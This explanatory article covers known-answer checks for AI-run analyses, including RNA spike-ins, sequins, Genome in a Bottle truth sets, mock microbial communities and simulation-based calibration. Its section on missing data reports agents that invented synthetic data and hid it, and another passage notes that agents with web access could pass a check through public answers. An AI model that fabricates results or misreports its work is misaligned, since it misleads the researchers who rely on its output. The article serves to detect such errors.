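# Known-answer checks and positive controls for AI-run scientific analyses

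## What is a known-answer check, and what goes wrong without one?

A known-answer check tests a data analysis by running it on input whose correct output is already known and comparing the result with that output. Chemists and clinical laboratories relied on such checks long before anyone used language models to analyze data. The checks are now also useful for AI-run analyses, in which an agent (a language model that can call tools such as a code interpreter) chooses the steps, writes the code and runs it. The agent can build a pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw data into a reported result, without any person reading the code.

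Before a laboratory measures lead in the day's drinking water samples, a technician tests a bottle that a supplier has certified to contain 10 micrograms of lead per litre. This bottle is a positive control, which contains a known effect that a working analysis must find. The technician then tests a bottle of purified water, the negative control, in which a working analysis must find nothing. No instrument reads exactly 10.00 every time, so the laboratory sets a tolerance, the largest difference from the known answer that still counts as a pass. With a tolerance of 10%, any reading from 9 to 11 passes. If someone has typed the wrong dilution factor into the software and every reading is half its true value, the certified bottle reads 5 and the technician stops work. The purified water still reads zero, because half of zero is zero, so the negative control alone would not have revealed the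 error.

A check's detection rate is the share of wrong analyses that it flags. Its false alarms are correct analyses that it rejects, as when a sound instrument reads 11.2. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more errors, and how many more depends on the size of the errors. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, graded the same computed answers to 670 atmospheric-science problems at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose only from 60.0% to 61.9%, so nearly all of the answers marked wrong at 5% were off by more than 20%. A check also gives false alarms when its "known" answer is wrong, as happened with some of these problems. An audit flagged defective answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates that the problems came from, and removing those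 templates raised the models' scores by 6 to 18 percentage points.

Known answers come from a few places:

- a physical reference, such as the certified bottle
- a simulation, or an artificial signal added to real data
- a published result
- a physical law, or a bound on how large the answer can plausibly be

A system can do well on positive controls and poorly on negative ones. *VERITAS* (2026) describes an AI system that tests hypotheses on medical images, with 37 hypotheses that the data should support (positive controls) and 12 that the data should refute (negative controls). Frontier models reached the right verdict on 84% of the positive controls and 59% of the negative ones, compared with 72% and 80% for open-weight models. The frontier models more often answered "inconclusive" when a hypothesis stated an effect in the wrong direction, a weakness that the positive controls could not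 have shown.

### Errors that raise no alarm

*microbiONT* describes a platform in which a language model writes commands for identifying microbes from their DNA, and distinguishes "loud" failures from "silent" ones. A failure is loud if, for example, the model invents an option that a program does not have, because the terminal rejects the command and the user knows at once. A silent error is a plausible but wrong result that comes with no crash or warning. For example, a valid command with faulty logic may assign DNA to the wrong organisms.

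Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, measured how often this happens in CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics. They set fourteen tasks that called for CAMB, a standard program for predicting patterns in the cosmic microwave background, and prepared a reference curve for each. They ran each task ten times in each of three configurations (a language model alone, CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent with it), for a total of 420 runs. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. They counted a run as a wrong computation if the code produced output of the right shape from broadly correct settings, but the curve scored below 0.5 out of 1 for agreement with the reference.

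The bare model's failures were obvious, since about 91% of its runs produced no valid output. CMBAgent without documentation was more dangerous because about 47% of its runs were wrong computations. Documentation raised the mean score from 0.15 to 0.85, but two tasks still went badly. In Task 10, most runs left out one setting that controls how CAMB scales its output. The resulting curve's amplitude was off by a factor of about 100,000, and nothing in the run flagged the error.

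A subtler case came from a separate set of problems, in which CMBAgent planned and carried out longer analyses. One asked for a fit to supernova data. Such data can constrain the share of dark energy in the universe, but not the Hubble constant, the present rate of cosmic expansion, unless something else establishes the supernovae's true brightness. The agent started from a flat prior, treating every value of the constant between 50 and 90 as equally likely before seeing the data. It got the same flat spread back and reported it as a measurement. A flat spread over that range has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of about 11.5, and since published values mostly lie between 67 and 74, the result would look plausible. Rawat and Flek say the agent departed from the task by letting the Hubble constant vary in the fit, but the prompt they print asks for the constant by name. The agent's fault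 was failing to warn that the data could not determine it.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited agents on 1,054 data-science tasks from three benchmarks, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent called DS-STAR, which repeatedly verifies its own plans, scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of these cases, or 38% of all tasks, it had returned a wrong result that looked normal. For example, one agent was asked to set two top-five rankings side by side, but it joined every row of one to every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. The audit covered only zero scores, so it leaves out silent errors in answers that earned partial credit.

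Yan and colleagues' own system, RADAR, checks each operation against what it has already observed in the data, and it reduced the number of silent errors to 289. RADAR also explores the files differently from DS-STAR, so a fairer comparison is with RADAR without runtime validation, which made 377 silent errors. By that comparison, validation removed 88 silent errors, a little under a quarter.

The same problem appeared in clinical data with a stronger model. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, but withheld the paper and its code. Of 27 runs, 18 required a statistical analysis, and 17 of those finished. In six of the finished runs, the agent worked in chat or coding mode from a statement of aims.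 All six produced a main cohort of 5,794 eyes instead of the published 5,978. In every repetition, the code dropped 184 eyes because it used a strict inequality at the boundary of the group. The model could recall the published figure when asked without any files, but its runs still reported 5,794.

Supplying a full analysis plan mostly fixed the cohort error but introduced others. One run split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the reference. Its concordance, the share of patient pairs that a statistical model ranks in the right order, was 0.867 instead of 0.749, which looks like a better model to a reader without the reference. The same run also reversed one finding, confidently reporting that better initial vision was associated with a shorter period of good vision.

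Repeating an analysis does not protect against errors of this kind. In *SpikeLab*, van der Molen, Cheney and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the brain recording with the most good-quality units (roughly, neurons) in the auditory cortex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a recording with 69 units in all three of its runs, although the database held one with 208. It used the same search function every time, and that function relies on incomplete labels.

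Newer models do much better where the procedure is clear. On *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a test of brain-imaging tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.994 out of 1 with a written protocol and 0.949 without one. Ran and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was 97.6% accurate on textbook calculations. Open-ended research is still hard. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 56 problems drawn from physicists' own projects, and no configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. A pass also required the write-up to meet certain essential criteria, so not every failure was a wrong number. Nobody can yet give one error rate for AI-run analyses as a whole because, as the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* notes, published studies differ too much in their tasks and in what counts as an error.

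### When the data are missing

An agent can also fill a gap with invented data. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three tasks whose data files were empty or badly insufficient. The only honest response was to say that the task could not be done. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 63 runs. When the instructions forbade the agent to stop or report failure, it used synthetic data to finish the task in 36 runs and did not disclose this in 13 of them. Removing those instructions reduced the undisclosed cases to 2, but agents still used synthetic data in 35 runs.

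In one run, Claude received a sensor file with nine column headings and no rows. It reported 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that appeared nowhere in the data, and wrote a maintenance schedule for them. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a similar incident in the earth sciences, in which a download failed and agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers.

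These rates come from traps and should not be read as rates for ordinary work. Ran and colleagues found that invented calculations were rare and occurred only in smaller models, but their textbook problems supplied every number the models needed. The danger seems to arise when data are missing. A known-answer check could miss this problem because the control file is normally present and loads without trouble. An agent could analyse that file correctly and then make up the real data.

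### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 30% of 1,000 AI-run analyses are wrong, a rate within the range that Yan and colleagues' audit would suggest. Suppose also that a check catches 70% of the wrong analyses and falsely fails 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analyses | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Check rejects | 210 | 35 | 245 |
| Check passes | 90 | 665 | 755 |

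Of the 755 analyses that pass, 90 are wrong, or about 12%. The check has cut the risk by more than half, and roughly one passed analysis in eight is still wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of analyses that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct analyses that the check rejects, the share of passed analyses that are wrong is

*w*(1 − *d*) / [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

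The risk that remains after a pass depends heavily on *w*, the share of analyses that were wrong to begin with. With the same check, that risk is under 2% if *w* is 5% and about 32% if *w* is 60%. Real checks can also detect far fewer than 70% of errors. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026), the automatic checks missed 47 of 65 planted defects.

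In the formula, *d* is an average over different kinds of error. The check might catch 210 of the wrong analyses every time and never be able to catch the other 90, just as the purified water could never reveal the wrong dilution factor. Running the same check again would then catch none of those 90. A second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. If it catches 70% of the remaining 90, and also falsely fails 5% of correct analyses, about 4% of the analyses that pass both checks are wrong. If it misses the same 90, the share is 12.5%, slightly higher than after the first check alone, because the second check removes some correct analyses and no wrong ones.

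*Phantom Evidence* (2026) measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of a result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an analysis picks the right item out of 100 with 90% accuracy, and a real negative control shows that it would do so 1% of the time without the claimed effect. The ratio is 90, which is strong evidence. If the answer has leaked, and the analysis would pick the right item half the time even without the effect, the ratio drops to 1.8. For the check in the table, a correct analysis passes with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.30, so the ratio is about 3.2. If the check cannot expose a particular error, a pass is equally likely with or without that error, so the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the error is absent.

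Several of the studies above include empty passes of this kind. Rawat and Flek's supernova runs scored 0.97 against the literature because the score covered only the dark-energy share and not the Hubble constant. In Wu and colleagues' study, five of the runs that lost 184 eyes still matched the reference concordance of 0.749 exactly, so a tester who compared only that figure would have passed all five. RADAR's checks mainly cover how operations combine and transform data. Transformation errors fell from 12.4% of delivered answers under DS-STAR to 3.7% under RADAR, while errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

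Zhong and colleagues had two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each assess 36 claims from published Alzheimer's studies against raw patient data three times. All 18 runs produced numbers that the code could regenerate and passed a set of checks for data-processing errors. But each model disagreed with the reference conclusion in 29 of its 108 judgements, always about whether the evidence was strong enough for a firm conclusion. For example, one association held up in only 68% of resampled versions of the data, so the reference classifies it as undetermined, but Claude classified it as supported in all three runs. The checks for processing errors could not detect this kind of disagreement.

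## How do samples of known composition test a sequencing pipeline?

Sequencing pipelines are a good example of these checks because laboratories can buy samples whose composition is already known. To sequence a sample, a laboratory breaks its DNA into short fragments, and a machine turns the fragments into millions of short strings of letters called reads. To study which genes are active, the laboratory first copies the sample's RNA into DNA. A pipeline then matches each read to its place in a reference genome, and either counts the reads from each gene or lists the variants, the places where the sample's DNA differs from the reference.

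### Artificial RNA in known ratios

A spike-in is a known quantity of artificial material that a technician adds to a real sample. It passes through the same machine and code as the sample. Because the control and the real data arrive in the same file, an AI agent running the analysis cannot load the control and find the real data missing.

The best-known RNA spike-ins come from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). The standard set has 92 artificial RNAs, each 250 to 2,000 letters long. In *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments*, Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues (2011) tested an early set of 96. When they sequenced the controls alone, fewer than 0.01% of the reads matched the human genome, so a pipeline is unlikely to mistake them for human genes. Read counts rose in proportion to the amount of RNA over a millionfold range, though they also depended on each RNA's length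 and chemical composition. Two controls gave such odd counts that Jiang and colleagues suspected the standards had been mixed incorrectly.

Most studies measure a ratio, such as a gene's activity in treated cells relative to untreated ones. Manufacturers therefore sell the 92 RNAs in two mixes. *Assessing Technical Performance in Differential Gene Expression Experiments with External Spike-in RNA* (Munro, Lund and colleagues, 2014) describes four groups of 23 RNAs, each with a set ratio between Mix 1 and Mix 2: 4:1, 1:1, 2:3 or 1:2. A technician adds Mix 1 to one set of samples and Mix 2 to the other, so the 1:1 group serves as a negative control and the others as positive controls. The paper prints the third ratio as both 2:3 and 3:2. *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study using the Quartet and MAQC reference* gives it as 2:3, and a tester who used 3:2 would mark a correct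 analysis as wrong.

Biologists usually report such ratios as base-2 logarithms, so a doubling is 1 and a halving is −1. The 4:1 group should come out at 2. The table shows the values a correct pipeline would give for each group, and the values it would give after each of three mistakes an agent could make: swapping the sample labels, doubling every count in the first sample, and taking natural logarithms instead of base-2.

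| Group (Mix 1 : Mix 2) | Correct | Labels swapped | First sample doubled | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 1:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2:3 | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.41 |
| 1:2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |

Swapped labels reverse every sign, the scaling error adds 1 to every group's value, and the wrong logarithm shrinks every value by about 31%. The 1:1 group alone would reveal only the scaling error.

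The choice of score also affects which errors the controls can catch. Munro and colleagues rank the controls by p-value and compute the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a control with a real difference ranks ahead of one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of a difference but doesn't change its p-value in an ordinary two-sided test, so the AUC would not change. A tester has to look at the signed ratios to catch a swap.

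For a shift that affects every group alike, Munro and colleagues give the formula

*R* = *r* × (*E*₁/*E*₂),

where *R* is a group's true ratio, *E*₁/*E*₂ is the measured ratio, and *r* is a single number for all the groups. Without bias *r* is 1, and in the doubling example it is ½. Such a shift does not always come from a mistake in the code. Munro and colleagues compared RNA from human brain with a general human reference RNA. The two differ in their share of messenger RNA, the kind that carries instructions for making proteins. After the laboratories had filtered out most other RNA, the spike-ins made up a larger part of the brain sample. A tester who insisted on exactly 2 for the 4:1 group would have rejected a sound pipeline.

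Munro and colleagues had data on this pair of samples from 12 laboratories, and 11 of them distinguished real differences from absent ones about equally well. At the other laboratory, the AUC for the smallest difference was below 0.7. In one experiment on rats, the AUC was above 0.9 for every ratio, but the amount of RNA needed to detect a difference reliably varied considerably between ratios. So even a pipeline with a high AUC can pass on the abundant controls and miss changes in genes that produce little RNA.

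Technicians add ERCC controls after isolating the RNA, as the review *Nanopore direct RNA sequencing and the epitranscriptome* notes, so the controls cannot reveal earlier errors. If someone swaps the labels on two tubes before that step, each tube receives the mix that goes with its wrong label, and the ratios still come out right. Some laboratories put Mix 1 into every sample, which makes all the true ratios 1:1, so the controls cannot reveal swapped labels at any step. The controls also do not test how a pipeline names the organism's own genes. An agent could use an outdated gene list or wrongly translate one database's identifiers into another's, and all 92 controls would still be correct because they have their own names and reference sequences.

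### Using the controls to correct the data

Some researchers also use spike-ins for normalization, which means rescaling read counts so that samples can be compared. This is necessary because one sample may produce twice as many reads as another just from being sequenced more deeply. The usual methods assume that most genes are equally active in both samples, which is wrong if a treatment changes most genes at once. Spike-ins seem to avoid this problem, because the pipeline can scale each sample until its spike-in counts match those in the other samples.

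Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, found the ERCC counts too unreliable for the standard versions of this method. They used the same two human reference samples as Munro and colleagues, plus three treated and three untreated zebrafish samples. The share of reads from spike-ins varied widely between samples and was consistently higher in the treated fish. When they compared two untreated fish samples, in which most genes should show no change, scaling by the spike-ins shifted the measured changes as a whole away from zero.

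Risso and colleagues kept the controls in their own method, RUV. It uses them to find patterns of unwanted variation, then estimates separately how strongly each gene follows those patterns. RUV gave reasonable results with the same ERCC counts but did better with a larger set of the organism's own genes, partly because only 59 of the 92 ERCC controls were abundant enough to use.

Risso and colleagues were worried partly because spike-ins took a larger share of reads in the brain sample. Munro and colleagues trace this effect to a harmless cause, the difference in messenger RNA, but that does not explain the two untreated fish samples. Tran and Might (2021), in *cdev*, note that researchers disagree about using ERCC controls for normalization, but still call them the only source of experimental ground truth. They compiled 15 public data sets with spike-ins for testing normalization methods,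 but only 7 to 37 controls per data set had enough reads in every sample to be useful.

*Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA sequencing* (2017) describes a more direct test, in which researchers put two different sets of spike-ins into wells that each held one mouse cell. They added the sets separately to some wells and as a ready-made mixture to others. If uneven pipetting mattered, the ratio between the two sets would have varied more in the wells where they were added separately. The researchers found no significant difference, and the variance due to pipetting was at least ten times smaller than the variance of the scaling factors. They concluded that spike-in scaling is reliable enough for routine use with single cells. *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* is less favourable, because the ERCC counts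 in cells from three people depended on whose cells they were, which would bias a comparison between those people.

This dispute matters less for checking a pipeline than for correcting its data. Swapped labels move the 4:1 group's log2 ratio from 2 to −2, a sixteenfold error that uneven dosing is unlikely to produce. A 20% scaling error, however, could easily go unnoticed.

### Sequins

A cell can cut and join the RNA from one gene into several forms. Each ERCC control has only one form, so these controls cannot test whether a pipeline distinguishes those forms. *Spliced synthetic genes as internal controls in RNA sequencing experiments* (Hardwick, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes spike-ins called sequins that have several forms. It also describes sequins for fusion genes, which arise when two genes join, as happens in some cancers.

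Deveson, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Representing genetic variation with synthetic DNA standards*, made synthetic DNA called sequins to test how well variants are detected. They took stretches of human DNA and reversed the order of the letters, so that GATTC becomes CTTAG. A reversed stretch has the same letters and the same kinds of repeats as the original, so it is about as hard to sequence and align, but it no longer matches the human genome. Its reads align instead to an artificial chromosome that the tester adds to the reference. The team built known variants into 36 pairs of these sequences, and the two members of each pair represent the two copies of a chromosome that a person carries.

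They then added the sequins to a well-studied human DNA sample and ran a standard pipeline on the result. These are the shares of variants that it found:

| Type of variant | Sequins | Real variants in the same sample |
|---|---|---|
| Single letter, on one copy | 95% | 99% |
| Single letter, on both copies | 99% | 99% |
| Short insertion or deletion, on one copy | 95% | 93% |
| Short insertion or deletion, on both copies | 100% | 98% |

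Performance on the sequins thus predicted performance on real variants to within four percentage points. Deveson and colleagues could not build some variants in highly repetitive DNA, where pipelines also have the most trouble, so the comparison leaves those out.

Sequins can also show how rare a variant can be before a pipeline's reports become unreliable. In a tumour sample, a mutation may appear in only a small fraction of the DNA. Deveson and colleagues diluted their variants in steps down to 1 part in 4,096 and set the pipeline to catch 75% of the true ones. At a dilution of 1 in 128, 94% of the variants it reported were real, but at 1 in 256, only 54% were. An agent that reported mutations with equal confidence at both levels would be wrong nearly half the time at 1 in 256.

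### Human genomes with published answers

A human genome contains millions of variants, far more than anyone could plant. Genome in a Bottle (GIAB), a consortium led by the US standards institute NIST, characterizes DNA from a few people and publishes a list of correct answers, called a truth set, for each. Two of its most widely used samples are HG001 (also known as NA12878) and HG002.

Nobody knew the variants in these genomes in advance, so GIAB determined them by combining data from several sequencing technologies and several variant-calling programs applied to the same person's DNA. GIAB accepted a result where the methods agreed, or where a known weakness of one method explained the disagreement. Those stretches of the genome are its confident regions. If the truth set has no variant at a position in these regions, the sample matches the reference there, so a tester can count false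 positives as well as missed variants. The truth set can't be used to check results elsewhere in the genome, including in some medically important genes.

Suppose the confident regions hold 1,000 true variants and a pipeline reports 1,030 variants there, 970 of which are in the truth set. The pipeline has made 60 false discoveries and missed 30 true variants.

- Precision, the share of reported variants that are real, is 970/1,030, or 94.2%.
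- Recall, the share of real variants that the pipeline found, is 970/1,000, or 97.0%.
- The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 970 / (1,030 + 1,000), or 95.6%.

If the pipeline also reports 200 variants outside the confident regions, none of these figures change.

Different mistakes affect recall and precision differently. An agent that forgets to filter out weak candidates might find 980 of the true variants along with 420 false ones, which raises its recall to 98% but lowers its precision to 70%. If it uses coordinates from a different version of the reference genome, hardly anything matches and both scores fall close to zero. Chromosome 21 makes up between 1% and 2% of the genome, so a pipeline that skips it loses only one or two percentage points of recall. A tester who tolerates a three-point drop would miss this error without separate scores for each chromosome.

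The tester can also make mistakes. Many laboratories sequence only the exome, the 1% to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. If a tester scores exome data against all the confident regions, recall will be close to zero even for a perfect pipeline. Another mistake is to use an outdated truth set. NIST lists versions 2.19 and 3.3.2 of its small-variant benchmarks as deprecated, and an agent that follows an old tutorial could easily download one of them.

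Developers can tune their programs to published answers. In 2016, GIAB and precisionFDA, a platform run by the US Food and Drug Administration, held the first blind test of this kind, a contest that included HG002 before its truth set was public. There was no clear evidence that developers had tuned their methods to HG001, but the scoring covered only relatively easy parts of the genome. The second contest, the precisionFDA Truth Challenge V2 of 2020, covered harder regions. Twenty participants submitted 64 sets of variants, based on short reads and two kinds of long reads. The organizers withheld the expanded truth sets for HG002's parents until entries had closed. Machine-learning methods scored best on long reads, and on short reads the best methods compared each read with a graph of many known variants instead of a single reference sequence.

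The newest benchmark for HG002 replaces the list of variants with the person's complete genome, including both copies of each chromosome. Genome Informatics' *The Q100 project* (2023) describes this as a move from a "variant benchmark" to a "genome benchmark". The name Q100 refers to a quality score of 100, which means one error in 10 billion letters (the score is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the error rate). According to *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, version 1.1 covers all 46 chromosomes from end to end, except the interior of some highly repetitive arrays, and has no detectable errors over 99.4% of the genome.

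It adds 918 million letters, or 15.3% of the genome, that were missing from earlier benchmarks. A pipeline could therefore score 99% on one of those benchmarks without being tested on that part of the genome. The limits of variant calling are also clearer now. The Pathologist reports that a genome rebuilt from variants called against the standard reference covers about 93% of HG002. The best method for assembling a genome from its reads without a reference covers 99.94%.

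GIAB is extending the approach to cancer. In May 2026 it announced its first public draft benchmark for single-letter mutations and short insertions and deletions in a tumour, based on a complete genome assembly of a pancreatic cancer cell line (GIAB, 2026).

### Mock microbial communities

Microbiologists often sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or faeces to learn which microbes live there and in what proportions. To test the pipeline, a laboratory can mix known amounts of known microbes and sequence this mock community in the same way.

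The measured proportions will usually be wrong even if the code is perfect, because some cells break open more easily than others and some DNA copies more readily. In 2019, McLaren, Willis and Callahan proposed a simple model of this bias in which each species has a fixed efficiency. A species' measured share is its true share multiplied by its efficiency, rescaled so that all shares add up to 100%. Here is the model applied to three invented species in two samples.

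| Species | Efficiency | Sample 1, true | Sample 1, measured | Sample 2, true | Sample 2, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33.3% | 6.7% | 80% | 36.4% |
| B | 4 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 10% | 18.2% |
| C | 10 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 10% | 45.5% |

The measured share of species B is too low in Sample 1 and too high in Sample 2, although nothing about B or the method has changed. The error in a species' share depends on what else is in the sample, but the ratio of two species is off by the same factor whatever else is present. The true ratio of B to A is 1 in Sample 1 and 0.125 in Sample 2, and the measured ratios are 4 and 0.5, both four times too large.

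A pass mark that requires every measured share to lie within 10% of the true one would therefore fail a correct pipeline on both samples. It is better to measure the efficiencies once, using a mock community and a pipeline that the laboratory trusts, and then check that a new analysis reproduces the same ratios. If an agent's code assigned half of A's reads to C, the ratio of C to A in Sample 1 would rise from 10 to 21. The laboratory can also use the efficiencies to correct measured shares, by dividing each share by the species' efficiency and rescaling. This works only for species in the mock community, and only if the laboratory handles real samples in the same way.

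Mock communities contain few species compared with the hundreds in a typical soil sample. The Critical Assessment of Metagenome Interpretation (CAMI), a series of open contests, uses larger, simulated communities. Its organizers generate reads from hundreds of genomes, many of them unpublished at the time, and developers submit their results before they see the answers. The simulated reads test the software thoroughly but contain no laboratory bias except what the organizers program in. Laboratories can also add a known quantity of bacterial cells or artificial DNA to a real sample. *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* describes this as a way to turn proportions into absolute amounts. Unlike artificial DNA, whole cells also test the step in which the laboratory breaks cells open.

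### How AI agents do on these samples

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten sequencing and gene-analysis tasks. One was to find the variants in exome data from NA12878. Another used simulated reads, so the correct count for each RNA was known exactly. A third used real data from a family, modified to include a mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in three of the children.

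Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. All of these models are about a year old and well behind the current ones. The figures measure completion, not accuracy. Another language model, GPT-5.1, did the grading, with instructions to put completion ahead of correct results. The grader had a field for the F1 score on the NA12878 task, but Fa and colleagues do not report the values, so their results show that agents can run a variant-calling pipeline to the end but not how good the variants are.

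Fa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 four times on nine of the tasks and compared the answers. It reported the same cystic fibrosis mutation every time, and its RNA counts in the simulated task had a correlation of 1.000 between runs. Correlation is a lenient test, though, because it would still be perfect if the agent had doubled every count in one run. On a task that asked for mutations shared by two lines of evolved bacteria, the answers from the four runs had no overlap on average.

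Next, they damaged the input files once for each of the ten tasks, and the agent noticed the damage in seven. In six tasks, they replaced about 90% of the letters in some or all of the read files with N, the symbol for an unreadable letter, and set every quality score to the minimum. The agent noticed all six. In the other four, the damaged files still looked normal to a program, and the agent noticed only one, a table of gene counts in which every entry was 777. It missed a results table filled with constant values, 1,600 extra A's inserted at random places in bacterial genomes, and scrambled information about the cystic fibrosis family. In that last case, it went on to report a wrong answer. These numbers are rough because each task had only one trial, but the damage the agent missed is the kind that leads to silent errors.

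On the NA12878 task and two others, the agent flagged the unreadable data but then tried to work around it, typically by running a different analysis or downloading reference files. This could undermine a known-answer check, because the agents had internet access and the truth set for NA12878 is public. A tester who sees only a good final score cannot be sure that it came from the reads.

Fa and colleagues also added irrelevant files to see whether the agent would use them, and it did in two tasks. In one, it included the *E. coli* genome in a comparison of a different group of bacteria because the file name had the same ending as the others. In the other, it searched for bacteria in a database of viruses. A mock community would expose the second mistake at once, since the pipeline would find few or none of the bacteria the laboratory had put in.

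A control run of this kind tests only the code and settings that the agent used in it. Even on the simple RNA-counting task, GPT-5.2 chose three different combinations of settings in four runs. If a laboratory asks an agent to analyse a GIAB sample and then, separately, a patient's sample, the agent may use a different pipeline for the patient than the one the control tested. The laboratory can avoid this by saving the code from the control run and running it unchanged on the patient's data. Spike-ins don't need this precaution as long as the agent processes them together with the rest of the sample.

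## How can simulated data test a statistical model?

Many analyses estimate something that a laboratory can't prepare as a physical sample with a known value, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. A tester can still create a known answer by simulating the data. In a parameter recovery test, the tester chooses values for the model's unknown quantities (its parameters), generates artificial data from those values, runs the analysis on the data and compares the estimates with the chosen values. If the simulated drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, a working analysis should give an estimate of roughly 5 points.

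A simulated effect of 0, like the 1:1 spike-ins, cannot reveal a reversed sign, so it is safer to try many values and plot the estimates against the true ones. If the analysis works, the points lie near the diagonal. A flat band means the estimate does not depend on the true value. This plot would have exposed the problem with the CMBAgent supernova fit, which returned its own prior for the Hubble constant.

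A model can be at fault even when its code is correct. If its predictions depend only on the product of two parameters, values of 2 and 6 fit the data as well as 3 and 4, so neither parameter can be recovered even if the model predicts perfectly. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) note in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that systems in which language models build theories of human behaviour often favour predictive accuracy over recoverable parameters. Their own system includes a component that removes redundant parameters.

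### A variance in place of a standard deviation

An analysis can give the right estimate with the wrong uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics, the prior is a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before anyone sees the data, and the posterior is the updated distribution afterwards. A 68% interval is a range that holds 68% of the posterior. Its coverage is the share of such intervals, over many data sets, that contain the true value. If the data really come from the model, Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration* explains, 80% intervals should contain the true value 80% of the time. (Stan is a widely used program for fitting Bayesian models.)

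Suppose an agent has to estimate a mean from 16 measurements that scatter around it with a known standard deviation of 2. With a flat prior on the mean, the correct posterior is centred on the average of the measurements and has a standard deviation of 2/√16 = 0.5. Textbooks usually describe a normal distribution by its variance, the square of the standard deviation, but Stan and many other programs take the standard deviation. The agent passes the variance, 4, and the program treats it as the standard deviation, so the posterior standard deviation becomes 4/√16 = 1. The 68% interval is now the average ± 1 instead of ± 0.5.

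The estimate is still correct, so a test that compares only estimates would pass. Coverage reveals the error. The average lands within 0.5 of the true mean in 68% of data sets and within 1 of it in 95%, so the nominal 68% interval covers about 95%. The size of the error depends on the standard deviation that the tester simulates:

| True standard deviation | Value passed | Interval width compared with the correct one | Coverage of the "68%" interval |
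|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | half | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 68% |
| 2 | 4 | double | 95% |
| 3 | 9 | triple | 99.7% |

The error doesn't show when the true value is 1, because 1 squared is 1. But people tend to use 1 when they write a quick simulation.

One simulated data set is not enough, whatever the true value. With a standard deviation of 2, the faulty code's 68% interval contains the true mean 95% of the time and the correct code's only 68% of the time, so a tester who ran a single simulation would be more likely to reject the correct code. Twenty simulations separate the two fairly well. A tester who rejects any code whose 68% interval contains the true mean in 18 or more of the 20 simulations will reject the faulty code about 94% of the time and the correct code about 2.5% of the time.

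Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) make the same point about single simulations in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, but their example contains this mistake. The true value is 0, and the correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.5. They give 0.5 as the standard deviation and conclude that the truth is more than two standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation is about 0.71, so the truth is only 1.5 standard deviations away. Their argument still holds, but the error shows how easily even experts in checking such calculations can confuse the two quantities.

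### Simulation-based calibration

Coverage at 68% tests only one interval. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) in effect tests intervals of every width at once. It has five steps:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with that value.
3. Run the analysis on the data and take *L* random draws from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to *L*.
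5. Repeat the first four steps, ideally hundreds of times, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is right, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. To see why, let θ be the true value and *y* the data. The first two steps produce the pair with probability *p*(θ) *p*(*y* | θ). This equals *p*(*y*) *p*(θ | *y*), the probability of picking the data first and then drawing θ from the correct posterior for those data. Given the data, the true value is therefore one more draw from the correct posterior. If the code's *L* draws also come from that posterior, the true value is interchangeable with them and has a 1/(*L* + 1) chance of landing in any given position.

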